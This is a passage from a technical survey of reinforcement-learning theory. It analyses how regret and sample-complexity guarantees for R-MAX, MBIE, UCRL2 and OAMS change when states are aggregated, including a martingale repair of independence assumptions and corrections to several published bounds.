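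Jiao and colleagues use Q-learning, which stores value estimates but no transition model, and change the discount factor as learning proceeds. Lee and colleagues do not discount. In round k, their method gives weight k/(k + 2) to the usual update and the remaining weight to the starting estimate. If the starting estimate is zero, k/(k + 2) acts much like a discount factor that rises towards 1. In the table, sp is again the span of the optimal bias, and the rates omit logarithms.

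| Result | Data | Discount | Span needed in advance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS, Zamir and colleagues | one run | 1 - 1/T | no, but it shortens the early phase | regret sqrt((sp + 1) S A T) |
| Discounted planning, Zurek and Chen | any pair at will | 1/(1 - gamma) of order H/epsilon | yes | S A H / epsilon^2 samples |
| Undiscounted planning, Zurek and Chen | any pair at will | none | no | S A D / epsilon^2 samples |
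| Q-learning, Jiao and colleagues | any pair at will | changes over time | no | S A sp^3 / epsilon^3 to estimate rho*, S A sp^5 / epsilon^5 for a policy |
| Anchored value iteration, Lee and colleagues | one run | none | only the version for communicating MDPs needs no prior knowledge | 1/epsilon^2 in epsilon |

### What each proof uses

The next table sets the original guarantees beside the discounted route to regret. "None" means that the theorem holds in every finite MDP.

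| Algorithm and criterion | Structural need | Parameter | Proof step that uses it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, average reward | none, but the benchmark equals rho* only if the MDP is weakly communicating | mixing time T | the best T-step plan earns nearly the guaranteed value of any policy that mixes within T | trying T = 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| R-MAX, discounted bad steps | none | 1/(1 - gamma) | rewards beyond the horizon add at most epsilon | D/epsilon, for average reward in a communicating MDP |
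| MBIE, discounted bad steps | none | 1/(1 - gamma) | the same cut-off, and the limit on what one unknown pair can cost | D/epsilon, as for R-MAX |
| UCRL, expected regret | ergodic | longest expected travel time under any policy | every policy soon returns to its states, which corrects its estimates | D, with UCRL2's proof |
| UCRL2, regret | communicating | D | optimistic values of two states differ by at most D | the span of the bias, with a cap on the values |
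| FOCUS, regret | weakly communicating | span of the bias | (1 - gamma) V* stays close to rho*, and transition errors cost little | a cap that grows with T, if the span is unknown |

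## R-MAX with aggregated states: dependent samples and the martingale repair

Every guarantee so far assumes that the agent sees the exact state, and every bound grows with the number of states. If a state combines many variables, there may be far too many states to visit each one even once. State abstraction is one way to reduce this number. A function phi sorts the states into groups, and the agent sees only the group phi(s).

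In *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) study an agent that learns a model of groups of states while the environment still moves between the underlying states. They show that grouping breaks the usual argument for treating samples as independent, repair the argument with martingales, and prove a weaker version of the R-MAX theorem. The 2023 journal version omits the earlier draft's statement that samples in a communicating MDP are independent.

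The result covers groups that satisfy approximate model similarity. Write P(g | s, a) for the total probability that action a in state s leads to a state in group g. Two states s1 and s2 may share a group only if, for every action a and every group g,

    | r(s1, a) - r(s2, a) |  <=  eta_R
    | P(g | s1, a) - P(g | s2, a) |  <=  eta_T

If eta_R and eta_T are both 0, the groups behave as the states of a smaller MDP, and all the earlier results apply to it. Otherwise the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which its latest observation does not determine the probabilities of what happens next. Starre's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction*, calls this problem perceptual aliasing. In general, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad in such a problem, but approximate model similarity limits how bad it can be.

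### A model whose weights come from the data

A designer who knows the MDP can build a model of the groups by averaging. The designer gives each state in a group a weight omega(s, a), with the weights in a group adding up to 1 for each action, and averages the states' rewards and transition probabilities accordingly. The result is an ordinary MDP with |S̄| states, where |S̄| is the number of groups. Whatever the weights, any policy that depends only on the group earns nearly the same T-step total in this model as in the true MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

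    g = T eta_R + ( T (T - 1) / 2 ) eta_T |S̄|

The first term is the error in the rewards over T steps. The second comes from errors in the transition probabilities. With k steps left, each unit of misplaced probability can change the value by up to k. At most eta_T |S̄| of probability is misplaced at each step, and k runs from 0 to T - 1.

A learner cannot choose the weights, because its own history determines them. Suppose the agent has taken action a in a group N times. Starre and colleagues define

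    omega_X(s, a) = (number of those N tries that started in s) / N

These weights define a model, T_X, whose probability of moving to group g is the average of P(g | s, a) over the states where the tries began. The agent never sees the states, so it cannot compute T_X. It instead computes T_Y, the observed frequencies of the next groups. The analysis requires T_Y to be close to T_X.

### Two moves to B in a row

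Starre and colleagues show with a four-state example that the samples used to compute T_Y need not be independent. The example has only one action. States 1 and 2 form group A, state 3 is group B and state 4 is group C. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and these probabilities are reversed for state 2. B always leads to state 1, and C always leads to state 2.

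An agent that starts in state 1 moves to B on its first departure from A with probability 0.6. Its second departure starts from state 1 if the first led to B and from state 2 if the first led to C, so the second move goes to B with probability

    0.6 * 0.6  +  0.4 * 0.4  =  0.52

If the two moves were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. (The draft and the published version both have 0.321.) But a first move to B sends the agent back to state 1, so the actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

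| First two moves from A | Agent | Independent draws with the same individual probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0.36 | 0.312 |
| B, C | 0.24 | 0.288 |
| C, B | 0.16 | 0.208 |
| C, C | 0.24 | 0.192 |

Outcomes repeat more often than they would if the samples were independent, because each outcome gives information about the hidden state from which the next move starts. This MDP is ergodic, so the dependence isn't caused by states that the agent can't revisit.

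The target T_X also depends on the sampled outcomes, so two agents following the same policy in the same MDP can be estimating different probabilities. If the agent's first three moves go to B, B and C, all three started in state 1, and T_X gives B a probability of 0.6. If they go to C, C and B, one started in state 1 and two in state 2, and T_X gives B a probability of 0.47.

### Why Claim C1 does not carry over

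By Claim C1, no sequence of outcomes is more likely for an MBIE agent than under independent draws from a single distribution. This is false here. The sequence B, B has probability 0.36, so the single distribution would have to give B a probability of at least 0.6. The sequence C, C has probability 0.24, so it would also have to give C a probability of at least about 0.49. These add up to more than 1, so no such distribution exists.

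The proof of the claim removes only the dependence that comes from whether the agent tries again. In the four-state example, the agent is certain to try again, and the dependence comes from the hidden starting state, which makes some sequences more likely and others less likely.

The difficulty is that the tries are both dependent and differently distributed, and neither of the following arguments covers both. Starre and colleagues prove that T_Y would still satisfy the usual bound if the tries were independent but started from different states, because Hoeffding's inequality does not require identical distributions. Claim C1 deals with dependence, but only when the distributions are identical. Starre and colleagues list several earlier analyses of grouped states that avoid the difficulty by assuming independent samples.

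### The martingale repair

The martingale repair compares each sample with its expected value given the hidden state where it started, so it doesn't need a comparison with independent draws.

1. Give each group g a sign z(g), either +1 or -1. For the i-th try of a pair, let Z_i be the sign of the group that the agent reached, minus the expected sign given the state it left.
2. Once the hidden state and the action are fixed, the past has no further influence on the next state. Z_i therefore has mean zero given everything that came before, so the Z_i form a martingale difference sequence.
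3. No Z_i exceeds 2 in absolute value. Azuma's inequality then bounds the probability that the average of N of them exceeds epsilon by exp(-N epsilon^2 / 8).
4. The total difference between T_Y and T_X, added up over all groups, equals the largest such average over all choices of signs. There are 2^|S̄| choices, and the proof adds up their failure probabilities.

In the four-state example, let B have the sign +1 and C the sign -1. From state 1 the expected sign is 0.2, so Z_i is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and -1.2 with probability 0.4. From state 2 the expected sign is -0.2, so Z_i is 1.2 with probability 0.4 and -0.8 with probability 0.6. An agent that has just moved to B is more likely to move to B again, but the expected sign subtracted in Z_i is also higher, so the mean of Z_i is zero in both cases.

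The result is the abstract L1 inequality (L1 refers to adding up absolute differences):

    Pr[ sum over g of | T_Y(g) - T_X(g) |  >  epsilon ]  <=  2^|S̄| exp( -N epsilon^2 / 8 )

The hidden states appear only in the analysis, so the agent doesn't have to know them. (One line of the published proof conditions on the group instead of the hidden state. As printed, the four-state example refutes it, but the lines around it use the hidden state, which is what the proof needs.)

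The inequality holds for an N fixed in advance, but an agent may stop before it has made N tries. Setting the missing Z_i to zero solves this, because the sequence still has mean zero at every step. The inequality then bounds the probability that the agent makes N tries *and* has a poor estimate, which is also the form of Claim C1. One value of N is enough for R-MAX, because the agent reads its data on each pair only once, when the pair becomes known.

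T_Y may still be far from the transition probabilities of a particular state in the group. Suppose state 1 always leads to B and state 2 always leads to C. An agent that starts in state 1 sees only B, and one that starts in state 2 sees only C. Each agent's T_Y equals its T_X, so the inequality holds, but the two agents have completely different estimates for group A. Only a small eta_T makes T_X a good model of every state in the group.

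### Four times the samples

For a failure probability kappa, the inequality calls for

    N  >=  8 [ |S̄| ln 2 + ln(1/kappa) ] / epsilon^2

tries of each pair. The corresponding figure for independent samples has a 2 in place of the 8 and is otherwise almost the same. With 10 groups, kappa = 0.001 and epsilon = 0.1, the agent needs 11,072 tries instead of 2,768. (The lemma in the paper states the smaller figure, but its proof derives the larger one.)

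The factor of four comes from the version of Azuma's inequality in the proof, not from the dependence. That version uses only the fact that Z_i lies between -2 and 2. Once the hidden state is fixed, Z_i can take only two values, and they are 2 apart. A standard sharper version uses the width of this range and gives exp(-N epsilon^2 / 2), the same as for independent samples. With it, the figure in the lemma is correct as printed. Starre and colleagues do not make this refinement, but it means that the learner need not collect extra samples because of the dependence.

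An agent with a simulator can avoid this difficulty by choosing one state from each group as its representative and drawing all the group's samples from there. The samples are then independent and identically distributed, and the representative gets all the weight.

### R-MAX on groups

The adapted algorithm is R-MAX with groups in place of states, so a pair is a group and an action. A pair becomes known after m tries. Until then, in the agent's model, it leads back to its own group instead of to the fictitious state G0. Starre and colleagues assume that rewards are deterministic and that all states in a group have the same reward. They keep eta_R in the formula because the reward assumption is easy to relax.

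The proof follows the original one, with extra steps for the grouping. Let P be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair in the next T steps. Written as T-step totals, the argument is

    agent's total in the true MDP
      >=  its total when unknown pairs pay the maximum  -  T P
      >=  its total in the model with weights omega_X   -  T P  -  g
      >=  its total in the learned model                -  T P  -  g  -  (estimation error)
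      >=  best total in the true MDP                    -  T P  -  3g  -  (estimation error)

The second line is the explore-or-exploit lemma. The third holds because the averaged model is accurate to within g for any weights, including those determined by the agent's history. The fourth uses the abstract L1 inequality. The last line uses optimism and a comparison between the best plan for the groups and the best plan for the true MDP. The benchmark is demanding because it includes policies that can see the exact state.

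The theorem in the main text promises an average return of at least

    Opt - 3g - 2 epsilon

with probability at least 1 - delta, within a number of steps polynomial in |S̄|, the number of actions, T, 1/epsilon and 1/delta. Opt is the best average return among policies that mix within T steps. The number of underlying states does not appear.

As printed, the formula mixes two units, because Opt and epsilon are average rewards per step, while g is a total over T steps. The proof in the appendix divides by T and arrives at

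    Opt - 3g/T - 2 epsilon

which is the correct version. For T = 20, 10 groups, eta_T = 0.001 and eta_R = 0,

    g = 190 * 0.001 * 10 = 1.9

Subtracting 3g = 5.7 from an average that cannot exceed 1 would leave nothing. The correct loss is 5.7/20 = 0.285 per step.

This is still a large loss for states whose transition probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee becomes empty once eta_T reaches 0.0035. Part of the loss comes from the last line of the proof, which subtracts 2g even though another lemma in the paper shows that the best T-step totals in the two models differ by at most g. Using that lemma reduces the loss to 2g/T, or 0.19, which equals the bound for a designer who knows the MDP and plans with the groups.

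The mixing time T also increases the loss. In a communicating MDP, T can be as large as about sp/epsilon, where sp is the span of the optimal bias. The loss from grouping is then about 1.5 sp |S̄| eta_T / epsilon, which grows as epsilon shrinks, so demanding more accuracy can weaken the guarantee. With sp = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the published bound on the total loss is smallest at epsilon = 0.087, where it is 0.35.

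The theorem also requires a lot of data. With 4 actions, epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.05, the proof needs about 755 million tries of each pair to estimate the transition probabilities to within 0.0004. That is finer than the 0.001 by which states in the same group may differ. Again, some of this is slack, because the abstract L1 inequality already limits the *total* error over all groups, and the proof then multiplies it by the number of groups. Removing that factor cuts the requirement a hundredfold. Grouping still saves data, since by the same formula an agent that treated 10,000 states separately instead of in 10 groups would need about 470 million times as many tries of each pair.

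### Where ergodicity comes in

Starre and colleagues assume an ergodic MDP and attribute the assumption to the original analysis of R-MAX, but they do not refer to it again in their proof. The abstract L1 inequality needs only the Markov property of the hidden states. The rest of the argument, like the original R-MAX analysis, does not require the agent to return to a state it has left.

The proof uses ergodicity only in its final step, where it replaces the best T-step total from the agent's current state with the single number Opt. In MDPs that are not ergodic, this step still works, with a loss of at most another epsilon, if Opt takes the minimum over starting states, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition. The benchmark then has the same strengths and weaknesses as in R-MAX without grouping.

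The proof wrongly assumes independence in one other place, where it applies Hoeffding's inequality to the rewards from successive T-step phases. These rewards can be dependent because each phase starts where the previous one ended. Comparing each phase's reward with its expected value given the past, and applying Azuma's inequality to the differences, repairs this step as well.

### When R-MAX loses its guarantee

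An earlier result seems to contradict the adapted theorem. According to Starre and colleagues, *State abstractions for lifelong reinforcement learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) showed that R-MAX loses its guarantee when combined with an arbitrary state abstraction. The example uses approximate Q* similarity, which groups states if each action has nearly the same optimal value Q* in both. Every approximate model similarity abstraction is also an approximate Q* similarity abstraction, with a suitable error, but the reverse is not true, because two actions can be equally valuable and lead to quite different states.

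A small MDP shows how that can make R-MAX fail. States 1 and 2 form a group, and state 3 is alone. In states 1 and 2, "wait" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state 2. "Go" gives no reward in either state. It leads from state 1 to state 3, but from state 2 it leads back to state 2. Both actions in state 3 give a reward of 0.5 and lead to state 1. The best policy collects 0.5 per step from every state, so each action has the same Q* value in states 1 and 2, and the grouping has no Q* error.

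Suppose an R-MAX agent starts in state 1 and tries "go" first when both actions are unknown. It travels to state 3 and back m times, after which "go" is known and the model moves from the group to state 3 with probability 1. The agent has made only m tries in state 3 across two actions, so at least one action there is still unknown. It then tries "wait", which takes it to state 2, and continues until "wait" is known too.

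From then on the agent plans to visit state 3 again. With T = 20, its model predicts a total reward of 19 from going to state 3 and trying the unknown action, and 10 from waiting. But the agent is now in state 2, where "go" has no effect. R-MAX ignores new observations of a known pair, so the agent never corrects its model. Whatever the value of m, it chooses "go" on all but the last step or two of each plan and earns at most 1 in every 20 steps, when it could earn 10.

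Q* similarity means only that the two states are equally good for an agent that already behaves optimally. An R-MAX agent follows a plan that is optimal in its optimistic model, where the chance of reaching an unknown pair matters most. Taking "go" reaches an unknown pair with probability 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Model similarity limits that difference to eta_T, and the bound g covers every policy that depends only on the group, not just the best one. In the three-state example eta_T is 1, so the adapted theorem applies but guarantees nothing.

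The two results are therefore consistent. Abel and colleagues show that the original guarantee fails for some abstractions, while the adapted theorem gives a weaker guarantee for a narrower class. The four-state example of Starre and colleagues shows only that the standard *proof* fails under model similarity. They suggest that their technique could extend to approximate Q* similarity. The three-state example rules this out for R-MAX in its present form, because the loss there is at least 0.45 per step even though the Q* error is zero.

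## Extending UCRL2 and MBIE to aggregated states

Starre and colleagues write near the end of their paper that extending their result to MBIE and UCRL2 "requires adapting to slightly different assumptions". They list these as an ergodic MDP for R-MAX, a communicating one for UCRL2 and a non-communicating one for MBIE. In their earlier draft, they call the UCRL2 and MBIE assumptions slightly weaker than the R-MAX one. Starre's 2025 thesis repeats the list.

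As the earlier sections showed, only the list's entry for UCRL2 matches the original paper. Starre and colleagues themselves restate the R-MAX theorem without any condition on the MDP. Taken literally, the list would also mean that MBIE cannot be used in any MDP where UCRL2 works, although the MBIE theorem covers every finite MDP.

An extension has to allow for the possibility that the agent's model and the environment belong to different classes of MDP, because the agent plans with a model of groups of states while the environment moves between the hidden states themselves.

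### Which classes survive grouping

The answers in this subsection and the next are derived from the definitions, not taken from published results. Suppose we build the model of the groups by averaging, and every hidden state has a positive weight for every action. Any move that is possible between two states is then possible between their groups. Grouping therefore removes no routes, but it can add some, because the model lets the agent enter a group at one state and leave it from another.

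If the true MDP is communicating, the model is therefore communicating. If the true MDP is ergodic, so is the model, because a policy that chooses actions by group is also a policy in the true MDP, where it reaches every state and hence every group. The same reasoning shows that the model is unichain if the true MDP is unichain, and weakly communicating if the true MDP is weakly communicating.

A learner's weights come from its own data, though, and some may be zero. Suppose states 1 and 2 form a group and state 3 is alone. "Go" leads from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 1. "Wait" leads from either of these states to 2, and both actions lead from 3 to 2. This MDP is communicating with a diameter of 2. An agent that starts in state 2 and alternates "go" and "wait" always takes "go" from state 2, so its data contain no transition out of the group. If one in a hundred of the "go" actions taken in the group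 starts from state 1, the aggregated model estimated from the data is communicating, but its diameter is 100.

This can happen only if the grouped states differ a lot relative to the diameter. Let e be the largest error in the model. That is, for every state in a group, the model's reward is within e of the state's own, and its transition probabilities differ from the state's own by at most e in total, added up over the next groups. Under approximate model similarity, e is at most the larger of eta_R and eta_T |S̄|. Whatever the weights are, even zero,

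    diameter of the model  <=  D / (1 - e D / 2)      if e D < 2

where D is the diameter of the true MDP. The proof compares travel times.

1. Fix a target group. For every other group, let u be the expected time the fastest policy needs to reach the target from the best-placed state in that group. No u exceeds D.
2. From that best-placed state, the best action lowers the expected value of u by at least 1.
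3. In the model, the probabilities for that action differ by at most e in total, which changes the expected value of u by at most eD/2. So u still falls by at least 1 - eD/2 per step on average, and it starts no higher than D.

If eD is at most 1, the model's diameter is at most 2D. In the example with "go" and "wait", e is almost 2, so the bound does not apply.

### A trap inside a group

A communicating model does not imply a communicating MDP. One example is an MDP with three states and one action. In state g, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step and moves to s1 with probability 0.01. In s1, it gets 0 and moves to g with probability 0.02 and to s2 with probability 0.01. In s2, it gets 0 and can never leave. The model puts s1 and s2 in one group, x.

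The two states look similar because their rewards are equal and their probabilities of moving to g differ by only 0.02, which is eta_T. With equal weights, the model moves from x to g with probability 0.01 and back with probability 0.01, so it is ergodic, with a diameter of 100 and a gain of 0.5. In the true MDP, an agent that starts in s1 visits g twice on average and collects 200 in total. After about 300 steps it is in s2 and never receives another reward, so the true gain is 0.

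A learner could plausibly end up with equal weights. On average, 100 of its tries in x start from s1, so the weights are roughly equal after 200 tries. An R-MAX agent that marks x as known at that point keeps the misleading model forever. If an agent keeps updating its model, its estimated chance of reaching g falls to about 0.0002 after 10,000 tries.

Exchanging the roles of the model and the true MDP in the proof shows that, if e times the model's diameter is below 2, the agent can reach every group from every state in the true MDP. In the example, e is 0.02 and the model's diameter is 100, so the product is exactly 2, which is the point where the comparison of travel times stops working.

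The gain obeys a similar rule. If the model is weakly communicating, and sp is the span of its optimal bias, then from every starting state of the true MDP

    | rho*(true MDP) - rho*(model) |  <=  e + e * sp / 2

The proof substitutes the model's bias into the optimality equation and adds up the errors along the agent's path in the true MDP, which can have any structure. In the example, the rewards contribute no error and the span is 50, so the bound is 0.02 × 50 / 2 = 0.5, which equals the difference between the two gains.

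Starre and colleagues suggest that approximate model similarity makes precise the idea that a representation is "Markovian enough" for reinforcement learning to work. For long-run reward, what counts as enough depends on the MDP as well as the grouping, because the error has to be small compared with one over the diameter or the span. An eta_T of 0.02 may therefore be harmless in an MDP that the agent can cross in two steps but disastrous in one where it needs a hundred.

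### Rebuilding the UCRL2 proof

UCRL2's proof relies on the true MDP staying in the set of plausible MDPs. When states are grouped, there is no fixed MDP to take its place. The observed frequencies T_Y approach T_X, whose weights change as the agent gathers more data. A model with fixed weights may differ from T_X by a constant amount, in which case it drops out of the set once the confidence intervals are narrow enough.

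If the agent knows e, it can widen every interval by e. The table shows what then happens to each step of the proof.

| Step of the proof | With exact states | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | the argument with stacks of outcomes | the martingale inequality, for every number of tries |
| Optimism | the true MDP is plausible | the rewards and probabilities of each hidden state are plausible |
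| Optimistic values differ by at most D | the fastest true routes are plausible | the same, because of the wider intervals |
| Errors in the transitions | shrink as the agent gathers data | shrink to about eD a step, not to 0 |
| Chance in the next state | Azuma's inequality | the same, with means that depend on the hidden state |
| Number of episodes | at most one doubling rule's worth | the same |

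The optimism and diameter steps use the same idea as the comparison of travel times. In extended value iteration, the agent may choose any plausible reward and transition probabilities for each group, and the wider intervals include the values for the group's best-placed hidden state. For the diameter, this is the state closest to the target, so the optimistic model contains a route of at most D steps on average to any group. For optimism, it is the state with the highest bias, and choosing it in every group gives a gain of at least rho*.

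At each step, the wider intervals and the difference between the hidden state and the group average cost at most 2e in rewards and eD in transitions. The regret is therefore at most about

    34 D |S̄| sqrt( A T log(T/delta) )  +  e (D + 2) T

This is again a derivation, combining the steps in the table with the constant from UCRL2. With D = 10 and e = 0.01 (for example, 10 groups and eta_T = 0.001), the permanent loss is at most 0.12 per step. For the same groups and a mixing time of D/epsilon = 100, the adapted R-MAX theorem gives a loss from grouping of about 1.5 per step, which is more than the largest possible reward. UCRL2's loss does not depend on the accuracy epsilon, because its proof does not use a mixing time.

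Here D is the diameter of the true MDP. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (2012) extends UCRL2 to MDPs in which the learner knows that certain state-action pairs behave alike, which includes grouped states as a special case. Its bound instead contains the diameter of the aggregated MDP, which can be finite when the true one is infinite, as in the example with the hidden trap. But when eD is at most 1, the aggregated MDP's diameter is at most twice the true one, so the two can differ greatly only when the permanent loss is already large.

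For weakly communicating MDPs, a cap c on the span of the bias could replace the diameter, as in REGAL.C. Giving each group the highest bias of any of its states does not increase the span, so a cap high enough for the true MDP is also high enough for the groups. The loss should then be about e(c + 2) per step. The papers on grouped states discussed here do not prove this bound. In the hidden-trap example, the bound would be vacuous because the true span is 300.

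### Learning with approximate state representations

A learner rarely knows e. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014) studies a harder problem, in which the learner receives several candidate representations without knowing how accurate any of them is. A representation maps the history of observations, actions and rewards to a finite set of states. The simplest case is grouping the states of an MDP.

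They assume that some true representation gives a finite MDP that they call weakly communicating. This representation need not be among the candidates. By their definition, some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other, so in this report's terms the MDP is communicating and its diameter D is finite.

Their algorithm, OAMS, is built around UCRL2.

1. It starts with the same small guess, epsilon_0, for the error of every candidate.
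2. For each candidate, it widens the confidence intervals by the current guess and runs extended value iteration.
3. It chooses the candidate with the highest optimistic gain minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of states, the span of the optimistic values and the guessed error.
4. It follows the resulting policy and checks whether the rewards keep up with the prediction, allowing for chance and for the guessed error. If they fall short, it doubles the guess for that candidate and chooses again.

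The check in step 4 replaces a stricter one in OMS, an earlier algorithm from *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013). OMS rejects any candidate that yields less reward than it would if it were exactly Markov, so it could reject every candidate if all of them are only approximately Markov.

Ortner and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an accurate enough guess passes every check. The guess for a candidate therefore never exceeds twice its true error, or epsilon_0 if that is larger. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret for large T is at most

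    D max(epsilon_0, e) T  +  ( D S_phi sqrt(S_all) A + sqrt(N) ) sqrt(T)

where N is the number of candidates, S_all is the number of states in all of them together, and S_phi and e are the size and error of any one candidate. The bound holds for every candidate at once, so the learner does about as well as if it had known which one offers the best compromise between size and accuracy.

For example, suppose one candidate has 10 groups with an error of 0.01, another has 1,000 exact states, and there are four actions. If we ignore constants and logarithms and make epsilon_0 very small, the coarse candidate has the smaller bound for the first 160 trillion steps. After that, the permanent loss from its error outweighs its faster learning. The epsilon_0 term never disappears, even if a candidate is exact, but lowering epsilon_0 increases the other terms only logarithmically.

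The term that grows with T is unavoidable. Ortner and colleagues prove that the optimal gains of a communicating MDP and an approximation with error e differ by at most e(D + 1), and they construct examples in which the difference exceeds eD/56. In these examples, the true MDP has three states, two with reward 0 and one with reward 1, and the approximation merges the two with reward 0. With e = 0.002 and D = 50, the gains differ by 0.003, while the upper bound is 0.10. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to eD, though their constants are far apart.

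An algorithm can avoid the permanent loss if at least one candidate is exactly Markov. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm, UCB-MS, that under this assumption has regret of order sqrt(T) in any communicating MDP. OMS has the same rate under the same assumption. The argument with stacks of outcomes applies to the exact candidate because each of its state-action pairs has a single distribution of outcomes.

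### The dispute over independent samples

Starre and colleagues describe their R-MAX theorem as the first performance guarantee for learning a model from grouped observations, although OAMS appears to have provided one eight years earlier. They object that the OAMS analysis uses an inequality for independent, identically distributed samples, and an agent that sees only groups cannot be sure of collecting such samples.

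The objection concerns a lemma that the whole proof depends on. Ortner and colleagues compare the observed frequencies with the average of the true transition probabilities over the histories at which the agent took the action, rather than with a fixed model. They point out that this average depends on the history. In the notation for grouped states it is T_X, so their lemma and the abstract L1 inequality of Starre and colleagues concern the same quantity but are justified differently.

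The lemma is correct as stated, as a short calculation shows. Write S for the number of groups. After N tries, the lemma allows a total error in the transition probabilities of

    sqrt( 2 S ln(48 S A t^3 / delta) / N )

and a failure probability of delta/(24 t^2). The sharper form of Azuma's inequality gives exp(-N epsilon^2 / 2) for each choice of signs. There are 2^S choices of signs, SA pairs and at most t possible numbers of tries, and sharing the failure probability equally among them requires an error of

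    sqrt( 2 [ S ln 2 + ln(24 S A t^3 / delta) ] / N )

which is never larger than the first expression. The same argument works for the rewards. Starre and colleagues are therefore right that an inequality for independent samples does not prove the lemma, but the martingale argument does, without wider intervals. With this repair the 2014 regret bound stands.

They make a similar objection to *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits*. It uses Azuma's inequality for the transitions, but they write that it assumes independent samples instead of showing that the errors form a martingale difference sequence. They also include *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) among the papers that assume independence, explicitly or implicitly.

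That paper concerns MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities change over time. Its algorithm restarts UCRL on a schedule that depends on the total amount of change, V, and has regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S sqrt(A), up to logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues' earlier bound depends on the *number* of changes, so it is useless for an MDP that changes slightly at every step.

Grouped states look like an MDP whose transition probabilities change over time, because a group's probabilities change whenever the hidden state does. But if they can change by e at every step, the total change V can be as large as eT, and the regret bound becomes e^(1/3) D S sqrt(A) T. With e = 0.01, 10 groups and four actions, this is about 4D per step, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also does not apply directly, because in a changing MDP the time step determines the transition probabilities, as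 Starre and colleagues note, whereas in a group they depend on the hidden state and therefore on the agent's earlier actions.

### MBIE on groups

Grouping does not add any structural requirement to MBIE's proof. The planning results of Starre and colleagues include a discounted version that holds in every finite MDP. For any policy that chooses actions by group, the discounted values in the model and in the true MDP differ by at most

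    b = eta_R / (1 - gamma)  +  gamma eta_T |S̄| / (1 - gamma)^2

The best policy for the model is therefore within 2b of the optimal value, even compared with policies that can see the hidden state.

Claim C1 does not carry over, but the martingale inequality can replace it in the confidence intervals, as it did for R-MAX. Because MBIE plans with its data after every try, the inequality has to hold for every number of tries from 1 to m. MBIE already divides its failure probability among these numbers, so this requires no further division.

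The rest of the proof needs two additions of b. At every step the current T_X is plausible, so the optimistic value is at least the optimal value in that model, which is at most b below V*(s_t). On known pairs, the value of the agent's policy in the model differs from its true value by at most b plus the usual estimation error. The count of tries of unknown pairs stays the same, with groups in place of states. Therefore

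    V(A_t, s_t)  >=  V*(s_t)  -  2b  -  epsilon

on all but about |S̄|^2 A / (epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^6) steps, up to constants and logarithms. This too is a derivation. With gamma = 0.9, 10 groups, eta_T = 0.001 and equal rewards within groups, 2b is 1.8, when the largest possible value is 10.

Discounting also limits the damage from a hidden trap. In the example, the model with equal weights gives group x a value of 0.76 when gamma is 0.9, while the true value of s2 is 0. Multiplied by 1 - gamma, the error is 0.08 per step. It rises to 0.33 at gamma = 0.99 and approaches the full difference in gain, 0.5, as gamma approaches 1. Now eta_T |S̄| / (1 - gamma) has to be small, so the discounting horizon takes the place of the diameter.

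Deriving an average-reward bound from the discounted one therefore works badly for groups. If 1/(1 - gamma) is set to D/epsilon, the loss of 2b becomes about 2 eta_T |S̄| D / epsilon per step. With D = 10, epsilon = 0.1 and the same groups, that loss is 2, which is more than any policy can earn per step. The derivation for UCRL2 gives a loss of 0.12.

Updating after every try can keep MBIE from getting stuck where R-MAX does. In the three-state example from the analysis of R-MAX on groups, an MBIE agent without the cutoff m would record each failed "go", and its estimate for that action would fall until waiting looked better. With the proof's cutoff, it could get stuck just as R-MAX does.

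Starre's thesis goes further than the paper and claims, with a proof sketch, that the R-MAX theorem extends to approximate Q* similarity. The same three-state example shows that this extension fails without further conditions.

### Exploration bonuses

MBIE-EB extends more easily than MBIE. Its bonus relies on the reward plus gamma times the next state's V* having the same mean each time the agent tries an action in a given state. With groups, that mean depends on the hidden state, and V* can differ between states in the same group. We can instead give each group the highest V* of any of its states, which is fixed even though the agent does not know it.

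At each try, the reward plus gamma times this function of the next group then has a mean, given the hidden state, of at least the highest Q* in the group minus (1 - gamma) b. Azuma's inequality bounds the deviations from these means, and its sharper form gives the same bonus as before, with groups in place of states. The agent's estimates are optimistic to within b. The total loss is again 2b, and the agent does not need to know eta_T or widen its bonus.

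*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) studies MBIE-EB in two settings. In the first, the algorithm runs in an abstract environment built from the groups. Starre and colleagues point out that such an environment is itself an MDP, so learning in it is easier than learning from grouped observations. Each pair has a single distribution of outcomes, so Claim C1 applies and the only loss comes from the abstraction.

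The second setting concerns pseudo-counts, which estimate how often an agent has visited a state when there are too many states to count visits directly. If a pseudo-count is too high, the exploration bonus, which depends on the count, shrinks before the agent has enough data, and the algorithm can lose its guarantee. If it is too low, the agent uses far more samples than it needs. The paper shows that both can happen when MBIE-EB uses pseudo-counts, and that pseudo-counts can behave quite differently from what one would expect given the abstraction they implicitly define.
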